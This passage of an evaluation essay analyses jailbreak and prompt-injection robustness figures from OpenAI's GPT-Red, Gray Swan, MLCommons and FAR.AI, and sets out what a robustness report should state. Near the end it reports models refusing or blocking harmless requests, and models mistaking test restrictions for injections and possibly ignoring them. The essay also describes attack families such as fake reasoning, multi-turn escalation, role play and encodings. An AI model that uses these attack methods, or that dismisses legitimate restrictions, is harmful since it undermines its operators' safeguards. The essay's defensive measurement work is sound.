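OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red emphasises the first figure, expressed as a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The tasks resemble those used in training. OpenAI had also improved the grading to remove ambiguous cases, so attacks that only exploited the scoring no longer counted.

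The competition scenarios use indirect injections, which reach the model through a tool or document. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models, were slightly more robust than Sol, the flagship.

Both of GPT-Red's rates count successful attempts as a share of all its queries to the model. They are therefore not comparable with the 84% that GPT-Red achieved against GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios it broke. If each query had an independent 3.77% chance of success in every scenario, 15 queries would break

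1 − 0.9623^15 = 44%

of the scenarios. The true share could be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, or higher if GPT-Red learned from its failures. GPT-5.6 is clearly more robust than GPT-5.1, but the improvement is smaller than a comparison of 84% with 4% suggests.

The range of 50% to 89% comes from tests OpenAI designed to be hard. For one of them, the researchers measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked on a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Testing on only the stronger attacks lowers the score considerably. If four attacks work 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, a defender withstands 60% of attempts on average across all four, but only 35% across the two strongest. The researchers also withheld from training one dataset in each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which the model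 works with files and other software tools.

GPT-5.6 did worse against stored attacks than against GPT-Red itself, the opposite of what happened with most defences in the adaptive tests. This does not mean that the stored attacks were better, because the researchers had selected them for past success, while GPT-Red's queries include all its failed drafts. Label errors and ambiguous tasks also keep some of these scores below 100% for any model.

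The fake-reasoning test shows the clearest change. GPT-5.1, which was not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker, withstood 5.2% of these prompts, while GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red for several releases. The result shows that a developer can largely repair a known weakness, but it provides little evidence about weaknesses that GPT-Red never found.

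### How independent were the tests?

GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and many of the test attacks. If GPT-Red cannot generate a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 gets no training against it, and GPT-Red's test attacks do not include it either. Measured robustness on those tests can then approach 100% even though GPT-5.6 is still vulnerable to that kind of attack.

Withholding test data from training protects against only some forms of this problem. Tests on new prompts from GPT-Red show that GPT-5.6 has not simply memorised the old ones, and tests on new tasks and domains show that its resistance is not tied to a particular setting. Neither shows that it would resist a tactic GPT-Red does not use, because GPT-Red may have generated both the training and test attacks using the same tactics.

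The human-written attacks are the best check in the paper, because GPT-Red had no part in writing them. The only one that appeared to succeed had been graded incorrectly. But the competitors wrote these attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. Their tactics were also partly familiar, because GPT-Red had learned to use fake reasoning, the competitors' most successful strategy. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people try to get past a model's password protection, but those attacks were fixed in advance too.

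A later test by Gray Swan, which runs the public competitions, allows a more direct comparison between GPT-Red and outside attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model with further GPT-Red-style training. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its competitions in the first half of 2026 and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed.

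| Model | GPT-Red, success per query | Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |

GPT-Red's success rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, while Gray Swan's fell to about a third. The difference remains when both are measured per attempt. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Gray Swan's results would mean a success rate of 2.1% per attempt on Sol and 0.6% on Astra, a fall to just over a quarter. On Astra, 15 independent attempts at GPT-Red's rate would break at most 3.1% of scenarios, well below Gray Swan's 8.5%.

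The protection therefore seems to carry over to outside attacks, but it looks stronger when tested with the attacker involved in training. The comparison is limited because the scenarios differ and Gray Swan selected its attacks. Astra also differs from Sol in much more than its training against injections, so some of the gain on both tests may have other causes. The outside attacks had a higher success rate even though Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards enabled.

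### What happened with jailbreaks

Most of these results concern prompt injection, and the improvement did not extend to jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested it with attackers that build up to a harmful request over several turns and change their strategy in response to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. OpenAI found Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers versions released for ChatGPT that August, also reports robustness comparable to recent predecessors.

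This is some of the best evidence that training against one kind of attack may do little against another. A model can learn to ignore instructions from a web page without getting better at judging a request from its own user. However, OpenAI calls the jailbreak results provisional and expects them to vary more as the number of attempts rises, because a single mistake by the model or the grader is then enough to count as a failure. A small improvement could therefore have gone unnoticed.

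OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also used conversational attackers that it describes as quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, which OpenAI considers promising evidence that the robustness generalises.

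The conversational test is the more convincing of the two, because the way OpenAI built the fixed set favours new models. Attackers such as GPT-Red wrote those prompts to break earlier GPT models. If two equally robust models each fail on an independent, random 10% of prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts that broke the first model, the first will fail on all of them and the second on about 10%. OpenAI acknowledges that this selection lowers the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's high refusal rate still shows that it resists many attacks that worked on its predecessors, but the gap between its score and theirs is a poor measure of how much safer it is.

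Astra's training also included new robustness techniques, and OpenAI does not report their effects separately. Astra's better results therefore don't show that training on prompt injections eventually protects against jailbreaks. They are at least as consistent with the simpler explanation that OpenAI trained Astra against more jailbreaks.

The results for two other GPT-6 models, which ChatGPT began using in October 2026, are less consistent. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both resisted conversational jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts tested. GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6 Luna withstood 95.80%, down from 97.06% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's decline could reflect a harder test, since GPT-Red or the scenarios may have changed between the two tests.

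### Does the model simply refuse more?

A model can also resist attacks by becoming less useful. PIGuard, for example, stopped an assistant from completing many ordinary tasks. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that it ran tests for unnecessary refusals. It concludes that the robustness came from better resistance to malicious instructions, but gives no figures for those tests. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5.

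Those tests concern the model itself, and the filters around it can still block legitimate work. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before and can get in the way of harmless users.

A model trained against injections may also learn to distrust text from its tools and dismiss a genuine warning, a mistake that a count of refusals would miss. According to 鲍, OpenAI found that its newer models sometimes mistook restrictions in its tests for prompt injections. The models were supposed to respect these restrictions, but a model that treated one as an attack might ignore it and carry on with the task.

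## What should a report on robustness state?

Most published tests give the reader little more than a success rate. In a survey from May 2026, Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 of them judged attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone. They propose a wider set of measurements called Security Cube:

- For an attack, it records the ASR, how consistent the results are, how well the attack transfers, how evenly its successes spread over different models, how far it shifts a model's activations, and its cost in tokens and time.
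- For a defence, it records the share of successful attacks that the defence stops, the change in the model's performance on ordinary tasks, and the extra computation.
- For a judge, it records the gap between its ASR and the one people would report, its agreement with other judges, and its cost.

Some of these measurements can mislead. The consistency score is a standard deviation, so an attack that always fails gets the same perfect score of 0 as one that always works. DrAttack looks much steadier than ReNeLLM, with a score of 0.12 against 0.44, but its average ASR is 26% and ReNeLLM's is 67%. The gap between a judge's ASR and the ASR from human labels can also hide errors. A judge that misses ten successes and counts ten failures as successes makes 20 mistakes but has a gap of zero.

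Security Cube also describes each attack separately and does not measure union coverage. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the mean attack success rate of the 13 attacks tested was 23%, but ReNeLLM alone reached 79.5%, so measured robustness against all 13 was at most about 20%. Averaging also hides Gemini 3's weakness to one attack in *aiXamine* (2026), which gives the model a jailbreak robustness score of 70 out of 100. Gemini 3 scored 95 and 96 against two sets of fixed attacks but 20 against PAIR, which adapts to the target.

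### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for all similar patients. They argue that two ASRs can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence) and each estimates its quantity accurately (measurement validity). To check either condition, a tester first has to define what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and what attackers know and what resources they can use.

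One of their examples fails the first condition. An earlier study reported attack success rates on Llama-2-13B of 89% for a method that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG. The first method collected 392 responses to each request and kept the most harmful, while GCG collected only one. Because the first method had so many more attempts, the two percentages cannot show which method is better.

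Another study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request and compared them with plain requests sent once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama-2-7B 50 times, with more random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%. The two studies did not use identical judges, and the list of requests was the one that included a question about dating apps, so the 83% is poor evidence about the model's safety. But the result suggests that much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage came from extra attempts.

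To meet the second condition, they recommend checking that fulfilling each request would really be harmful, and reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack. One team found that its judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models.

### A standard test with secret attacks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that compares a model's responses to plain harmful requests with its responses to the same requests in disguise. MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks, released the test in October.

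The team started with about 12,000 public prompts and ran them on 12 models. They kept the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, giving preference to those that most models handled safely. Two people then chose 24 prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, and the team rewrote these 264 requests using known jailbreaks. Each attack is a single message, and none adapts to the model under test. The results cover 11 attacks on eight open-weight models, chosen mainly by number of downloads.

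A group of language models judges each response on two scales from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so a response that praises violence counts even if it contains no instructions. The main result is the resilience gap:

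gap = safe responses to plain requests − safe responses under attack

The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for violent crime, from 1.6% to 16.7%. Role play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with less than 15% for encodings and small changes to the text.

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or replied in a form the judge could not read. Testing the models on harmless requests in the same disguises would help separate these explanations.

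The judge is the test's main weakness. Compared with human labels, it flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. These cannot be its error rates on the benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even if every response were safe, and the reported rate is half that. The human-labelled responses were probably harder to judge than those in the benchmark. The judge's error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown, and nobody can use the published rates to correct the results.

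MLCommons also grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, partly to cancel errors that affect all models, but this does not cancel false alarms. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 2% for the reference and 10% for another model, and the judge catches every unsafe response but also flags 10% of safe ones. The measured unsafe rates would then be 11.8% and 19%. The measured ratio would be 1.6 instead of 5, which would raise the second model's grade from "poor" to "fair".

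### Secrecy and outside checks

MLCommons publishes its scoring rules and categories of attack but keeps the attacks, the rewritten prompts and the judge's component models secret. Developers could otherwise train on the prompts or tune their models to score well with the judge. A published attack on an open-weight model could also stay useful to criminals, since nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded. The secrecy is partial, because the 264 original requests come from a public set.

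MLCommons keeps full records for approved auditors, so outsiders cannot check the work without permission. After running the test, the team discovered that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models tested, to write its prompts. They disclosed the overlap and calculated that it could not change the model's grade, but a reader with only the published material could not have found the overlap. A member organisation has reviewed the attack code, though a review by an organisation with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

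A tester could also publish a grid with one row per request and one column per attack, showing only which attempts succeeded. If the requests and attacks were numbered instead of named, the grid would reveal no attack wording but would still let others calculate union coverage. It could also show criminals which models are weak on which kinds of harm, which is one reason MLCommons withholds such detail. The most dangerous categories might therefore have to stay private.

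### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, rates models by what an attacker would have to spend. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

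The requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain. The cost of finding one is roughly

price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The calculation assumes an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about 100. It also gives less weight to near-duplicates, so ten versions of one trick count for less than ten different tricks.

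| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102 to $206, none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307 to $581, none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives lower prices, with Grok and Gemini each jailbroken for under $300. Those prices come from a simpler calculation, the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who skipped the eight-request check would pay more, between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. The dollar amounts therefore depend on the attacker's method, and exclude the work of building the toolkit. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

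### What it means that two models held

FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,200, if one exists. This is a statistical limit, based on a search that found none. If none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all the combinations would. Among 100 million combinations, that still allows for up to about 300,000 successes, so the result rules out common jailbreaks but not rare ones. The estimate is also $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it cannot rank the models and domains where the search found nothing.

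The 75% threshold also leaves out less reliable attacks, and the judge's errors make it stricter than it looks. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only 69%, and an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even an attack that worked on every request would be expected to score 67%. The problem may be smaller in practice, because the strongest attacks may produce clearer answers that the judge recognises more easily. Ten expert attacks did pass the threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

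Filters are a more likely reason for the biology results. Timm and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the provider's system blocked before the model could answer. In every domain where a provider blocked at least 80% of them, the search found no universal jailbreak. This includes biology for all four models and every domain for Claude Fable 5, whose provider blocked 100%. The search also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol on chemical requests, although its provider blocked fewer than 3% of those in advance, so GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have resisted for a different reason than Claude Fable 5.

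The study did not test harmless requests, so it cannot show how much legitimate work these filters also block.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target, because running them across so many requests would cost too much. These are the attacks most likely to matter for a well-defended model. The British AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that one such method produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of its time, which were older than these two models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, though one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. Strong safeguards can thus greatly increase the effort an attack takes without making it impossible.

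### How developers report their own tests

According to FAR.AI, developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a new model with their previous one. These comparisons can show progress, but customers can't use them to choose between companies.

Even a detailed report can leave readers with a lot to work out. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the two main prompt-injection figures measure success over different numbers of attempts, and the fixed jailbreak set favours the new model.

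A report should also state when its robustness score was measured. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A score may therefore be too low a month after a fix, or too high because someone found an attack and had nowhere to report it.

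### What a reader needs

| Item | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Target | Version, test date, standing instructions, and which filters were on |
| Requests | Their source, the number of near-duplicates, and who checked that they are harmful; for a policy-based test, the policies |
| Attacks | Every attack family and the result for every setting tried, or at least a summary such as the Variant Sensitivity Measure |
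| Access | Whether the attacker had weights, probabilities or text only, and whether it saw a filter's scores |
| Budget | Attempts per request, computation and hours of human work, with success shown for several numbers of attempts |
| Adaptation | Whether the attacker could change its approach after seeing this target's replies, and whether the developer had trained against that attacker |
| Judge | The standard for success, and error rates for each target and attack |
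| Union coverage | The share of requests broken by at least one attack, and how many only one family broke |
| Harmless requests | The share refused or blocked, including some in the same formats as the attacks |

A few sentences can cover the main facts. Suppose a tester used five attack families on 200 harmful requests, with text-only access and up to 100 attempts each. The test took place on December 1 with all filters on, and two of the families adapted to the target. For 44 of the requests, at least one attack succeeded, and people confirmed all 44 successes. The system also refused 6% of 500 harmless requests.

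Measured robustness is then 78%. If the 200 requests are a random sample of a larger group, the 95% interval is about 72% to 83%. This interval accounts only for the choice of requests, so robustness against a wider set of attacks could be far below 72%.

### Decisions that a figure can support

A single successful attack justifies a repair, whatever the overall score. To check the repair, a developer can rerun the same attacks and add new variants, in case the model has learned to refuse only the old wording.

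A buyer can use a test to choose between two products if both faced the same requests, attacks, budget and judge. The comparison is unfair if the attacks were tuned to only one of them. FAR.AI found hundreds of working jailbreaks against two models and none against two others. That gap is too large for the judge's errors to explain, so a buyer has good reason to prefer the models with none. The MLCommons grades are a weaker basis for choosing, because false alarms could move a model into a different grade.

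A regulator can use a fixed test as a minimum requirement, since a model that fails is open to attacks that other companies already stop. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", so a pass should not count as proof of safety. Before a model with dangerous knowledge is released, testers need to adapt their attacks to the finished system, and experts need to check whether the model's answers would work, which FAR.AI did not test.

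These figures are not enough to predict how many people a product will harm. That also depends on how many users attempt an attack, which methods they choose, and what they can do with the answers.

### Can anyone estimate the risk from an untried attack?

The grid of requests and attacks allows a rough estimate, using a method that ecologists apply to species they have not yet seen. If the attack families in a test are a random sample from some larger collection, the next family from that collection should break about

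new behaviours ≈ behaviours broken by exactly one family / number of families

In the invented example at the start, three attackers broke six of ten behaviours, and five of those six each fell to only one attacker. A fourth attacker should therefore break about 5/3, or 1.7, more behaviours and lower measured robustness from 40% to about 23%. If several families had broken each of the six behaviours, the estimate would be zero, and the tester would have some reason to think similar attacks would add little.

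The estimate works only for attacks from the same collection, and nobody can randomly sample methods that haven't been invented yet. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Claude 3 Opus, the older encodings never succeeded, so the formula would have predicted a success rate of zero for their new encoding, which succeeded on 94% of requests.
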